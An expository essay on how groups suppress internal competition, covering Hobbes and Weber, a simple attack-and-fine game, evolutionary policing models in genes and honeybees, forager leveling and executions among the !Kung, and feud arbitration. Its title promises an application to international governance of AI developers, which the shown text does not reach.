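# State formation and the Leviathan: how human groups suppress violent competition among their members, and whether an international authority could do the same for AI developers

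## Why groups suppress competition among their members

State formation is the process by which a central authority comes to govern a territory and control the use of force in it. According to one old account, people without such an authority fight each other or live ready to fight, and a power strong enough to punish attackers makes them stop. Since the 1970s, evolutionary biologists have developed a similar account for genes, cells and insects. A group of them holds together when something limits the ways its members can gain at one another's expense, so that they gain mainly when the group does. This limiting is called suppression. Policing is the work of suppression, which takes effort and resources, whether the members police each other or a separate body polices them. Some writers now apply the same reasoning to AI developers, the companies and state projects that train the most capable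 AI models, and want an international authority to govern them.

### Hobbes on fear, Weber on force

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Anyone can therefore hope to take what a neighbor has, and has reason to expect neighbors to try the same. Hobbes wrote that people attack one another for three reasons: gain (competition), safety (diffidence, an old word for distrust) and reputation (glory), which includes fights over "a word, a smile, a different opinion."

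Hobbes's argument rests mainly on diffidence, by which he meant distrust of others. Even a farmer who wants nothing from anyone has reason to strike first. If some of the neighbors enjoy conquest and grow stronger with each victim, a farmer who only defends will sooner or later face more of them than the defenses can stop. Hobbes called striking first anticipation, which means mastering other people, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to be a danger. The neighbors can reason the same way about the farmer, so even if most of them want only to be left in peace, they end up fighting because none of them can be sure about the rest. Hobbes therefore counted as war the whole period in which everyone knows the others are ready to fight, including the time when nobody is fighting. People farm, build and sail little during such a period because they can't count on keeping the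 proceeds.

Promises alone do not help, because a person who gives up the right to attack while others keep theirs leaves himself open to attack. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," Hobbes wrote in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*. His solution is for each person to hand over the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. The sovereign, Hobbes's Leviathan, can then use their combined strength against anyone who breaks the peace. Human nature does not change, but a person's neighbor now has something to lose by attacking, so it becomes safe to leave him alone. Hobbes thought a sovereign could also gain power by conquest, sparing the lives of the defeated in return for obedience.

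His evidence was thin. He pointed to people who lock their doors even in a country with laws and officers, to reports of American peoples with no government beyond the family, and to what becomes of a peaceful country once civil war starts. He did not believe that the war of every man against every man had ever covered the whole world. (Kings, he added, do live armed against each other, though with less misery for their subjects.)

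Hobbes explained the state by its purpose, but the German sociologist Max Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, thought no list of purposes could define it, and defined it by its means. A state is a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a territory. Other people, such as licensed guards, may use force only as far as the state allows. This arrangement is fairly recent. According to a fuller translation of *Politics as a Vocation*, kin groups and many other kinds of institutions once used force as a normal practice. In Weber's account, the modern state begins when a monarch takes arms, offices and revenues away from those who hold them in their own right, much as capitalist firms took over from independent producers. This definition does not imply that states reduce violence, so whether pacification, a fall in violence after a higher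 power takes control, occurred has to be established from the evidence in each case.

### A game of attack

A simple game illustrates Hobbes's argument with numbers. Two neighbors each choose to keep the peace or attack, and the table gives the payoff to one of them. In the last row, an authority catches attackers with probability p and fines them F.

| | Neighbor keeps the peace | Neighbor attacks |
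|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |
| Attack, with the fine | 4 − pF | 1 − pF |

Without the fine, attacking earns 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful neighbor, and 1 instead of 0 against an attacker. So both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. If the authority catches an attacker with probability p and the fine is F, peace is the better reply to a peaceful neighbor when 3 > 4 − pF, and to an attacker when 0 > 1 − pF. Both conditions simplify to pF > 1. A fine of 5 is enough if the authority catches more than one attacker in five, but with a fine of 2 it has to catch more than half.

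Those payoffs describe Hobbes's first cause, gain, since attacking is the better choice even against someone who is certain to stay peaceful. We can isolate distrust by lowering the reward for attacking a peaceful neighbor from 4 to 2. Peace is now the best reply to peace, so two neighbors who trust each other stay peaceful. But if each thinks the other will attack with probability q, keeping the peace has an expected payoff of 3(1 − q), while attacking has one of 2(1 − q) + q, or 2 − q. Once q passes one half, attacking is the better choice, and the motive is fear rather than gain. A fine with pF > 1 prevents attacks in this version too, and it may rarely have to be imposed, because each neighbor knows that the other also faces it.

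The game idealizes the authority in two ways. First, it assumes the authority never fines the wrong person. If the authority also fines peaceful people with probability e, the condition becomes (p − e)F > 1, so an authority that fines the guilty and the innocent equally often deters nobody, however large the fine. Second, the game assumes that enforcement takes no effort and carries no risk. In reality, somebody has to catch the attackers and may get hurt doing it. Hobbes's subjects lend the sovereign their strength, but this is also a burden, and each of them would do better to leave it to the others. Gardner and West, in *Cooperation and punishment, especially in humans*, describe the same difficulty for evolution. Punishing often leaves the punisher worse off, so it is not obvious how the habit could arise. Biologists have had to explain how it does in creatures that cannot make a covenant.

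### Fair chromosomes and policed bees

An animal carries two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and each egg or sperm gets one of them. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an equal chance of being passed on, so a copy can do better only if the whole animal has more young. Some pieces of chromosome get into more than half of the eggs or sperm, which geneticists call meiotic drive, and they often carry harmful genes with them. Because this harm reduces the rest of the genome's chances of being passed on, a gene that stops the drive benefits immediately.

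*Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) traces the general idea to the biologist Egbert Leigh, who in 1977 compared the genome to a parliament that keeps small cabals from benefiting themselves by harming the whole group. Suppression of this kind can evolve quickly. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) describes the P element, a stretch of DNA that copies itself around the genome of fruit flies and damages some of their offspring. Researchers first detected it in the 1970s, and American fly populations evolved a way to silence it in less than 40 years.

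A worker honeybee's interests can conflict with those of the colony. Workers can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males, but other workers eat these eggs. Hobbes was therefore wrong about bees when he tried to explain why people cannot live together without a sovereign as bees and ants do. One of his answers was that for these creatures the private good and the common good are the same.

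The reason is partly relatedness, a measure of how far two individuals share genes beyond what chance would give. Frank puts a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons at 1/2, and to other workers' sons at 1/4 + 1/(2n), where n is the effective number of males the queen has mated with. The second figure is 3/4 with one mate, 1/2 with two, and 0.3 with ten, which is about right for a honeybee queen. When the queen has more than two mates, a worker therefore passes on more of her own genes by eating her sisters' eggs, so that the queen's sons replace theirs. The colony as a whole need not gain anything, because policing here only moves reproduction from one class of bee to another.

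Policing works very well in honeybee colonies. In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that when a colony loses its queen, policing stops and about 40% of workers lay eggs, compared with 0.01% to 0.1% when a queen is present. By their calculation, kinship alone would leave 54% of workers laying, so most of the restraint in a hive is enforced. Across nine wasp species and the honeybee, fewer workers try to lay where nestmates kill more of the worker-laid eggs. Workers also make few mistakes when policing. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that they kill about 98% of worker-laid eggs, but over two days remove only 9.6% of the queen's eggs from the cells that rear males and 4.1% from those that rear workers. In the terms of the game, p is close to 1 and e is under 0.1. Workers in one line of Cape honeybees still lay eggs that escape policing,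 possibly by mimicking the chemistry of the queen's eggs, and Ågren and colleagues note that lineages like this can bring down whole colonies.

Relatedness does not explain everything. Workers also police in some species whose queens mate only once, where relatedness alone would favor letting other workers reproduce, and *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) described the precise conditions for policing as still unclear. Two features of the hive matter for the human cases. First, it has no Leviathan, since thousands of workers police one another without the queen directing them. Second, the workers police by killing, which shows that a group can suppress competition very thoroughly without becoming gentle.

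The zoologist Richard Alexander applied the idea to people in books published in 1979 and 1987, using fair meiosis as his model. As Frank summarizes him, human groups competed hard against each other, and the ones that fought best had rules that kept their own members from outbreeding one another. Monogamy, one of Alexander's examples, evens out the chances of reproducing among young men, who are a society's most quarrelsome members and also its soldiers. On this view, peace within a group results partly from war with other groups, a claim that historians and modelers have since tried to test on whole societies.

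Other biologists applied the idea to the cells of the body. Leo Buss argued in 1987 that animals had to police rival cell lines. John Maynard Smith replied a year later that an animal grows from a single cell, so its cells are almost genetically identical and have little to compete over. He agreed that a larger unit forms only when something suppresses disruptive competition inside it. The two disagreed about how much of that suppression comes from restraint among near-identical relatives and how much from policing.

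### Frank's model

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank built a model in which both can happen. The first version, Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, led him to conclude that restraint among relatives is not enough for complex societies and that they need policing too. The fuller version comes from Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*. The fitness w of an individual, roughly its success in leaving offspring, is

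w = (1 − ca − dz)[ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄][1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

Here a is how much an individual puts into policing, z is how hard it competes, and ā and z̄ are the averages for its group. The bracket (1 − ca − dz) is the vigor the individual has left, where c and d are the amounts of vigor used up by each unit of policing and competing. The middle bracket is the individual's share of what the group has. Policing protects a fraction ā, which is divided equally, and members compete for the rest, so someone who competes twice as hard as the average gets twice the average share of it. The last bracket is how well the group does as a whole. Unpoliced competition, (1 − ā)z̄, reduces it, as when herders overgraze a common pasture.

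Without policing (d = 0), the level of competition settles at z = 1 − r, where r is relatedness to the group, and everyone's fitness is r. In a group of clones, r is 1, so nobody competes and fitness is 1. When r is low, members compete intensely and everyone's fitness is low. Even among N strangers grouped at random, r is 1/N rather than zero, because each individual is part of its own group.

A rare mutant that does a little policing loses some fitness, but its group does better, and relatives in the group tend to carry the same mutation. Frank found that policing spreads when r < 1 − c, where r is relatedness within the group and c is the fitness lost by policing. Policing therefore spreads most easily among unrelated members, because relatives already hold back and policing them does little good. People usually expect the opposite from a theory based on kinship.

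If r = 0.1, as in a group of ten strangers, and c = 0.2, the condition holds easily because 0.1 is well below 0.8. Without policing, members compete at 0.9 and have a fitness of 0.1. A mutant that polices at a level of 0.1 has a fitness of 0.1 × 0.98 × 1.09, or about 0.107, where 0.98 is the fraction of its fitness left after policing and 1.09 is the improvement in its group. This advantage of nearly 7% is large enough for natural selection to act on. If policing rises to 1, the last two brackets both equal 1 and everyone has a fitness of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. That is eight times their fitness without policing, even though policing uses up a fifth of what they have.

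In the same equations, policing also makes members more competitive. As policing rises, competing harder still carries no penalty (d is still 0) and still wins a slightly larger share of whatever policing misses. With these numbers, competitiveness (z) climbs from 0.9 toward 9. The increase goes unseen because policing stops nearly all of the competition. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, whose internal pressure does no harm until someone brings it to the surface. If policing is removed, the group is left about ten times as competitive as it was before policing began. This resembles Hobbes's remark about peaceful countries that slide into civil war, although the model gives no reason to think that people in particular work this way. When competing does carry a penalty, z stays lower and policing often remains incomplete.

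Frank also modeled groups in which some members have more resources than others. The same amount of policing then takes a smaller share of a strong member's resources, and the strong do most of it. In his example, with a policing cost of 0.1, members 7.5% above the average put in twice the average effort and members 7.5% below put in none. The strong members are a poor model of the first chiefs or kings, whom we would expect to be better off than their subjects. In the model, the strong spend their whole surplus on policing, and everyone has the same fitness at equilibrium.

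El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, found that the central result depends on an assumption that strongly favors policing. The formula assumes that an individual who polices gives up a share of what it would otherwise have. In a group with severe internal conflict, individuals have very little, so they give up very little by policing. When El Mouden and colleagues dropped this assumption, selection favored policing only at intermediate relatedness.

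A much cruder version of the change than the one in their model shows why. Suppose policing takes a fixed amount, c times a, from whoever does it, however badly the group is doing. A little policing then spreads only if r(1 − r) > c. With c = 0.2, this condition holds at r = 0.5 (0.25) but fails at r = 0.1 and r = 0.9 (0.09 in both cases). It fails at low r because strangers get too small a share of the peace their policing produces, and at high r because close relatives have little need for policing.

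El Mouden and colleagues found other obstacles to policing. Complete policing never evolves if policing cannot undo all the damage that selfishness does. It is also less likely to evolve in large groups. Existing policing survives more easily than new policing gets started, and if the same held for states, they would be harder to build than to keep.

Ågren and colleagues acknowledge the criticism of Frank's model but are more optimistic about enforcement in general. They built separate models for cases ranging from early replicating molecules to flowers and their pollinators, and in every one enforcement evolved over a wide range of conditions, as long as it did not burden the enforcers too much. They point out that unequal power keeps this burden small, as when one host controls many symbionts or a majority acts together against a single cheat. The disagreement is about the size of the burden.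 Policing is easy to explain when the burden is small, so the open question for any group is what made it small.

One answer for humans may be that members act together to get rid of the worst offender. In a second model by Frank, cooperative members accept a loss to expel or kill selfish ones, then live in a better group for the rest of the game. This model is closer than his first to what Christopher Boehm reported about forager bands and their would-be rulers.

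### Police forces and the limits of the comparison

The biologist Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, applied the theory to the 26 cantons of Switzerland, which run their own police forces under one federal criminal code. Kümmerli used crimes per head to measure selfishness, police spending per head to measure policing, and an index of similarity to measure relatedness. The index falls as a canton's population grows and as its share of foreigners rises. It assumes that people evolved to respond to cues of kinship and may still do so when they are barely related.

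The data matched the theory's first two predictions. In 2009, cantons whose residents were more alike had less crime at a given level of policing (a correlation of −0.81) and spent less on police (−0.54). In his figures, Geneva, where 39% of residents were foreigners, spent about 790 francs per person on police and recorded 141 crimes per thousand people. Appenzell Innerrhoden, a rural canton of under 16,000 people, spent about 240 francs per person and recorded 27 crimes per thousand.

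The prediction that matters most for Hobbes is that policing reduces crime, but cantons with more policing had more crime (a correlation of +0.70), most likely because crime leads cantons to spend more on police. So Kümmerli looked at changes between 2005 and 2007. In the 16 cantons that raised police spending, crime fell by an average of 3.6 per thousand people, and in the 6 that cut it, crime rose by an average of 1.8. The correlation between the changes was −0.44, just about statistically significant.

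This evidence is suggestive at best. Kümmerli warns that correlations cannot establish causation, and proposes laboratory experiments that deliberately vary similarity. The comparison over time also relies on crime figures from before the cantons collected them by a common standard. The index is the weakest part, because places with large populations and many foreigners tend to be cities, which could have more crime for reasons unrelated to anyone's sense of kinship. The findings fit evolutionary policing theory, but they would also fit several more ordinary theories.

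The condition pF > 1 applies unchanged to human societies, as it does to any two parties whose payoffs look like those in the table, because it doesn't depend on what the parties are. Frank's algebra could also apply, under conditions that would have to be checked. His r measures how strongly the group's average behavior correlates with the individual's, and shared genes are only one source of that correlation. Ratnieks and Wenseleers allow for "cultural relatedness", which comes from shared habits. If people copy the habits of those who do well, and habits cluster by group, the same equation might describe them, with copying in place of breeding. Nobody has measured the quantities that would show it does, and the Swiss index is far from being a measure of r.

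Group size is also a problem for the comparison. In a city of a million strangers, r is one in a million, and if policing has a fixed cost, nobody would do it just for their own share of the peace. Real police are paid salaries from taxes that somebody has to collect.

Frank's main model otherwise only resembles state formation. The police are ordinary members, with no separate body above them, no taxes, and no ruler who stops his subjects from robbing each other so that he can take more from them himself. The closest parallel to such a ruler in biology is probably what Frank calls domestication, in which a host keeps its symbionts from competing and benefits as a result. Leaf-cutter ants, for example, chew up some foreign strains of fungus and tend their own. The equations also don't include violence specifically, so competitiveness could equally mean murder or grazing too many sheep.

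Four questions apply to every human case, from a forager band to a proposed world authority. Do members suppress competition among themselves, as in a hive, or does a power above them do it? What methods do the enforcers use, and what makes those methods easy enough to sustain? Who benefits, the group or those who police it? What happens to the total amount of violence, counting fights with outsiders and killings by the enforcers?

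## Forager bands that hold down would-be rulers

Anthropologists have described many communities of a few dozen to a few hundred people in which no man can order another about. Chimpanzees and gorillas, by contrast, live under alpha males, and many human societies have had kings. For decades anthropologists attributed the equality of these communities to circumstances. Nomads can't carry much property, for instance, so none grows rich, and people who keep changing camps don't stay long under any one leader. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay et al., 1993) called such causes automatic and found them insufficient, because some communities of gardeners and herders are equally leaderless, though they live quite differently. The leaderless communities do share small local groups and a dislike of bossy people.

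The anthropologist Christopher Boehm concluded that forager bands keep themselves equal on purpose. Some men still try to dominate, but the others combine against them. The result is still a hierarchy, but with the followers on top, and Boehm called it a reverse dominance hierarchy. The group keeps a member from dominating it by ridiculing, disobeying, shunning, expelling or killing him, which is known as leveling. Leveling closely resembles the policing in a beehive, because the enforcers are ordinary members with nobody above them.

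Boehm supported the thesis with a survey of published ethnographies of foragers and settled peoples on several continents. A summary of his argument from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville lists sanctions that escalate from mild to deadly. People greet an overbearing man coolly, criticize and mock him, and openly disobey him if he gives orders. In more severe sanctions, they ostracize him, move away and leave him behind, drive him out, or kill him.

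Boehm pointed out that killing a leader is easy where he has no bodyguards or loyal police. Hadza foragers in Tanzania could kill a man by stealth at little risk. The Iliaura of Australia handed over a quarrelsome man, who supposedly had powerful magic, to avengers from another people. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief for making his own deals with outsiders, and Eskimo communities jointly killed men who kept murdering. Boehm left out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed people as sorcerers, because their ethnographer did not think they were consciously targeting aggressive people.

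A survey like this depends on what ethnographers happened to see and write down. It is good evidence that deliberate leveling is widespread, but we can't use it to estimate how often people go as far as killing. For that we need a count of cases from a single people.

### Insults and executions among the !Kung

Richard Lee, an anthropologist, began fieldwork in the northern Kalahari in 1963 among the !Kung, who call themselves Ju/'hoansi. Earlier ethnographers had reported that the !Kung had hereditary headmen, and in *The Dobe Ju hoansi*, Lee (2016) describes going to look for one. Lorna Marshall had named a man called Gao as the absent headman of the waterhole at /Gausha. Lee found Gao living in rags at Dobe, and Gao laughed when he heard he was a headman. Another man told Lee that of course they had headmen: "Each one of us is headman over himself!" The !Kung do have leaders, but they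 suggest and never command, and often they are outsiders who married into the group.

The best-known !Kung form of leveling is "insulting the meat." When a hunter kills a large animal, the others complain about how poor it is, and the hunter has to belittle it too. The P2P Foundation quotes a !Kung explanation: "In this way we cool his heart and make him gentle." The hunter has usually done nothing wrong. The others insult his kill before he can start to think himself important, while a joke is still enough to prevent it. Other sanctions involve refusing requests. One man told Lee that he had once refused to let another man hunt on his family's land because that man had been selfish with meat.

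The !Kung also killed each other. Lee was inclined to believe a book that called them *The Harmless People* until he heard them repeatedly date events by who had killed whom that year. He recorded 81 disputes, of which 10 were arguments without blows, 34 were fights without weapons and 37 involved weapons. He also found 22 killings between 1920 and 1955. All 25 killers and 19 of the victims were men, and 15 of the deaths occurred in feuds. Lee (2019), in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, puts the total at some 25 killings in 50 years, a rate like that of Detroit or Baltimore given the small population. Knauft (1987), in *Reconsidering Violence in Simple Human Societies*, noticed that violence among the Gebusi, who killed far more often than most peoples, followed a pattern similar to that of the !Kung, the Hadza and other very egalitarian peoples. Holding down would-be rulers evidently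 does not by itself keep homicide rates low.

Lee describes four of the !Kung deaths as executions. After a man named /Twi had killed two people, the community, in a rare show of unanimity, ambushed him in daylight. They shot him with poisoned arrows until, one informant said, "he looked like a porcupine." After he died, both women and men stabbed the body with spears so that everyone shared the responsibility. In another case, an ally of a dead man's son walked into the killer's camp and killed an older man whom people blamed for starting the fight. By general agreement, the older man's supporters did not resist, apparently because this settled the score.

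To Lee, it looked as if an egalitarian society had briefly turned itself into a state. It did not come very close to Weber's definition of one, because nobody claimed a lasting monopoly of force and the next angry man could still use his arrows. The executions also came only after other people had died, and some of the attempts Lee lists went badly. /Twi killed a third man and wounded a woman while his neighbors were killing him. Another man, Gau, survived two attacks in which four people died, two of them on his own side, before a young man killed him by stealth.

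### The execution hypothesis

Boehm later argued that killings of this kind, repeated over a very long time, had changed human nature. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham took up the idea. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) bases it on a distinction between reactive aggression, which is an impulsive response to a threat or challenge, and proactive aggression, which is planned. An alpha male of the usual primate sort needs reactive aggression to keep his rank, because he has to answer every challenger. The men who conspire to kill him use proactive aggression, choosing a moment when he can't fight back. Because the two kinds depend on different brain biology, executions could select against reactive aggression without reducing the capacity for planned killing.

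Wrangham calls the loss of reactive aggression self-domestication, because tame animals show the same change. When breeders selected silver foxes only for docility, the foxes also developed other features of domestic animals. Domesticated mammals tend to have smaller bodies, shorter faces, smaller teeth and less difference between the sexes than their wild relatives, and *Homo sapiens* differs from earlier humans in the same ways. The oldest known skulls of our lineage, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already have short faces and small teeth. Aggressive conflicts are also roughly 100 to 1,000 times rarer within human groups than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos.

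Language makes a joint killing safer for the killers. Chimpanzees sometimes kill members of their own group, but a chimpanzee can't tell another whom it wants dead, find out whether the other agrees, or arrange a time and place to attack. Whoever moves first against an alpha may find himself alone. People can settle all this beforehand by talking, and then attack together. In the models of policing, the outcome depended on how large a burden the enforcers carry. Wrangham proposes that talk made that burden small, though Gau's two failed attackers show that it was not always small in practice.

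Even rare executions could have had an evolutionary effect. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, estimates that this selection has acted for at least 12,000 generations. Suppose that a gene for a hot temper reduced its carriers' reproduction by 0.1%. After 12,000 generations, the odds of carrying it would have fallen by a factor of 1/0.999^12,000, or about 160,000. This simple calculation ignores chance and assumes that selection was constant, which nobody can check.

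The theory covers more than bullies, because a coalition that can safely kill the strongest man in the group can kill anybody. In Boehm's account, a person could be killed for causing trouble, being consistently selfish, or supposedly bringing bad luck. Wrangham compares cooperative behavior under such a threat to a tax that people impose on themselves to stay out of danger. Boehm thought the moral emotions came from this threat, which over many generations would have favored people who conformed easily and felt shame.

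The weakest point is the number of executions. Nobody knows how common they were in the Pleistocene, the period that ended about 11,700 years ago, and the modern record is thin because the practice tends to disappear quickly. *Lethal aggression in mobile forager bands* examined 21 societies and found that individuals acting alone committed more than half of the lethal attacks. Executions within the group were only one of several causes. Wrangham also admits that the skeletal changes might be separate adaptations unrelated to temper.

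### Other explanations, and the tyranny of the executioners

Wrangham compares nine explanations for human docility. For example, women might have preferred gentler mates, or hunters might have preferred gentler partners. Wrangham objects to both because a strong enough bully does not need anyone to choose him. Unless a coalition stops him, he can take food and mates by force, as a male lion feeds on what the females kill. Weapons are another possible explanation, since they let weak men kill strong ones, but people had well-balanced throwing spears by 400,000 years ago, and so did other human species that show no sign of self-domestication. Other proposals, such as shared child care or crowding, might explain why people became more tolerant in general, but not the downfall of the best fighters.

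Kimbrough, Myers and Robson (2021), in *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication*, accept that selection worked against violent men but think it happened through the killing of their children. Killing a newborn is much safer than killing its father, elders were often present at births, and a two-word phrase is enough to organize it. Some linguists think human language had not developed beyond such phrases until about 200,000 years ago, which would be too late for elaborate conspiracies to have started self-domestication. The evidence for infanticide as the cause is, by their own account, largely circumstantial. But they also cite a figure that counts against the execution hypothesis. Among the Ache, foragers of Paraguay, researchers traced 87 deaths of men aged 15 to 54 over 80 years, and only one was a killing by a member of the victim's own band. A single small population can't refute a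 theory about the distant past, particularly if selection had already removed most of the bullies.

Kimbrough and colleagues also question the assumption that the bully acts alone. A few violent brothers could protect each other and dominate everyone else, and they could plan as well as their victims can. A coalition of executioners can become a tyranny in the same way, since its members decide who counts as a troublemaker. Wrangham finds no consistent evidence that forager women form coalitions to control aggressive men. The coalitions that do so are made up of adult men. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, note that in many mobile forager societies, notably in Australia, older men jointly hold ritual or political power over everyone else. The men in such a coalition may be one another's equals, but their equality does little for the women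 and young men outside it. Leveling therefore protects adult men from one another much more reliably than it protects anyone else from them.

### Taking a share

Recent work supports Boehm's claim that foragers deliberately maintain equality, but proposes a different motive. In *Fiercely Egalitarian*, Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025) compared four African forager groups using a database of ethnographies whose paragraphs staff have coded by subject. They analyzed 666 observations found under headings such as community heads, social control and accumulation of wealth, which cover reports of hierarchy as well as equality. The groups are unlikely to have a recent common ancestor, so their similarities are probably not just inherited from one.

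Six practices kept people equal in these four groups. People moved often, had open access to resources and information, shared widely, gave leaders no power to coerce, decided by consensus, and enforced the norms on one another. Three of the groups live largely on what they obtain from day to day, which anthropologists call an immediate-return economy. In all three, people formed coalitions to put down anyone who acted superior. The fourth has more of a delayed-return economy, in which people put labor into things that benefit them later, and it used fewer methods of keeping people equal. The comparison doesn't show how typical these practices are, because Thomson and colleagues chose African foragers for being among the most egalitarian. In an earlier worldwide search, the first 400 paragraphs they coded contained more descriptions of hierarchy than of equality.

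Even the most egalitarian groups are not very equal. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) reviewed the evidence and found inequality in seven domains: bodily condition and skill, social connections, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, property and land, and reproduction. They propose to call a society egalitarian if circumstances let most people secure their own food, status and autonomy. A society can be egalitarian in this sense even if nobody wants equality, because each person resists being worse off than the others and can move to another camp if they dislike a leader.

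An experiment with the Hadza directly tested whether foragers become equal by giving freely or by taking from those who have more (Spokane Public Radio, *Are people wired to be greedy or generous*, 2026). *The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, 2025), a preprint later published in *PNAS Nexus*, reports the results. The team worked with 117 adults at 11 camps in 2019 (Washington State University, *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*). Each met an interviewer in private, away from camp, and started with either more or less food than an unspecified campmate. The food was banana chips (Eurasia Review, *Egalitarianism Among Hunter-Gatherers*). Participants could then give some to the campmate or take some, whereas most earlier experiments had allowed only giving. The researchers promised to keep the choice anonymous.

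Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) reports that among people who started with more, 40.9% gave some away and 30% took even more, which leaves about 29% who changed nothing. Among those who started with less, 58.8% took from their campmate, often more than they needed to make the shares equal. Taking everything was the most common single choice, although few participants were wholly selfish. The shares came out roughly equal only when the person choosing had started with less.

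In a real camp, a person who has less can act. He sees that a neighbor has a lot of meat and tells him to hand some over, with insults if necessary. Anthropologists call this demand sharing. Hobbes's subjects and Frank's police face the problem that enforcers bear a burden while everyone gets the benefit. Demand sharing avoids this problem because the person who demands the meat gets to eat it. Everyone in the experiment chose in private, so it can't measure how much generosity depends on an audience, but it does suggest that the Hadza would share less if their neighbors could not see what they had.

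### How equal were Pleistocene foragers?

Boehm believed that "before twelve thousand years ago, humans basically were egalitarian" (quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Hail Christopher Boehm*). Many social scientists have assumed the same, largely from evidence about recent foragers such as the Hadza and the !Kung. Singh and Glowacki think these peoples are a poor guide to earlier foragers. Farmers and later industrial societies occupied rich river valleys and coasts long ago, so the foragers whom anthropologists could visit lived on the land that was left. Boehm later excluded settled and hierarchical societies from his database of 150 forager societies as unsuitable models of the Pleistocene, and so assumed much of what he wanted to show.

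Singh and Glowacki list settled or partly settled foragers in 34 regions of the world. In the 1500s the Calusa of Florida, who lived mainly by fishing, had 50 to 60 villages under a hereditary ruler who collected tribute and supported full-time soldiers. Societies like this tend to arise where food is dense and predictable. People were already exploiting such places in the Middle Stone Age, and Singh and Glowacki infer from remains at 27 sites that large, settled or unequal societies existed by 120,000 years ago.

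Their case against a uniform past is stronger than their case for early inequality. Most of the 34 examples are less than 12,000 years old, and the oldest they mark as unequal, on the Russian Plain, dates from 18,000 to 12,000 years ago. For earlier periods, they argue from what the environment would have allowed. A more varied past doesn't refute the execution hypothesis, since chiefs also need allies and a group of men can kill a hot-tempered man in a ranked society as well as in an equal one. But it is harder to believe, given that variety, that one kind of band exerted the same pressure everywhere for 300,000 years.

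Singh and Glowacki argue that even the !Kung had stronger, hereditary leaders until the 1920s, when Tswana and Herero herders moved in and took over much of the leaders' work. Lee thought instead that the newcomers had introduced the idea of a headman because they wanted someone to deal with. The disagreement is mostly about whether the position was inherited, since Marshall, who did report headmen, wrote that they could not coerce anyone, and an observer in 1928 credited them only with "considerable influence."

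### What leveling depends on

Singh and Glowacki discuss an explanation of why some societies are unequal and others are not. A man who controls a good patch of land can take from his followers until they would do better to leave. If a follower produces y on the patch, could get v elsewhere, and loses m by moving, the leader can take at most y − (v − m). With y = 10, v = 10 and m = 1, the leader can take only 1. If the follower could get only 4 elsewhere, the leader can take 7. A !Kung has claims to at least two territories, one through each parent, and gains a claim to a spouse's territory by marrying. So v is high, and m is low because the !Kung have few possessions. They also move when they quarrel, and often camp apart for a few weeks or months until tempers cool.

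Leveling also works best in small groups. At !Kung waterholes with 30 to 50 people, serious disputes broke out every three or four months. Where 100 to 150 people gathered, disputes broke out every two or three weeks, so about three times as many people had about six times as many disputes. In a small camp, everyone can see what everyone else brings home. Meat is hard to hide and spoils if nobody eats it, but other wealth keeps better. Stibbard-Hawkes told Baylor University that the Hadza have very different ideas about sharing cash or grain than about sharing meat, and Hadza with more exposure to markets and farming were slightly more willing to accept unequal outcomes.

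Would-be rulers remain in these bands even while the group holds them down. P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* quotes Boehm on the "potentially explosive political tension" in any such group, which he thought theories of the state should take into account. The !Kung were willing to let someone else do their policing. In 1948 the Tswana appointed a headman at !Kangwa, and his court soon became popular because it relieved people of having to settle serious conflicts under the threat of retaliation. Two more killings followed in the Dobe area, the second in 1955, and then none until the 1970s. Lee warns against giving the court too much credit for this.

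A band can execute a dangerous man on its own only if his relatives allow it. Boehm noted that where clans avenge their members, killing a bully can start a feud, so the safest executioners are members of the bully's own clan.

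## Feud and arbitration without a state: medieval Iceland and the Enga

A feud is a series of retaliatory attacks between kin groups or households, governed by shared rules. Anthropologists have long argued that feuding can serve some of the purposes of law, because anyone who considers attacking a neighbor risks retaliation from the neighbor's relatives. Medieval Icelanders and the Enga of Papua New Guinea enforced their own claims this way for generations, but both arrangements eventually broke down.

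### How a feud can restrain violence

In a feuding society, a killer's whole group is liable for the killing. The avengers may kill his brother or cousin instead, and if the two sides settle, his relatives help pay the compensation. Suppose, as in the game of attack, that a man gains 1 by attacking, and his group of 20 then owes 5 in compensation, split equally. He pays only 0.25, so the attack is still worth it to him. The other 19 lose 4.75 between them and gain nothing, so they have good reason to stop him, and they live close enough to do so. Much of the policing therefore falls to the offender's own family, and it fails if relatives no longer feel bound to pay.

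Feuding groups also count their losses, and a group that has lost one man is supposed to kill only one in return. But people feel their own losses more keenly than other people's. If each side values its own injuries 20% higher than the other side does, every act of revenge is 1.2 times as severe as the one before, and the tenth is about six times as severe as the original offense. An outsider whom both sides trust can prevent this by deciding what each injury is worth. The side that owes can then pay in cattle or pigs instead of lives.

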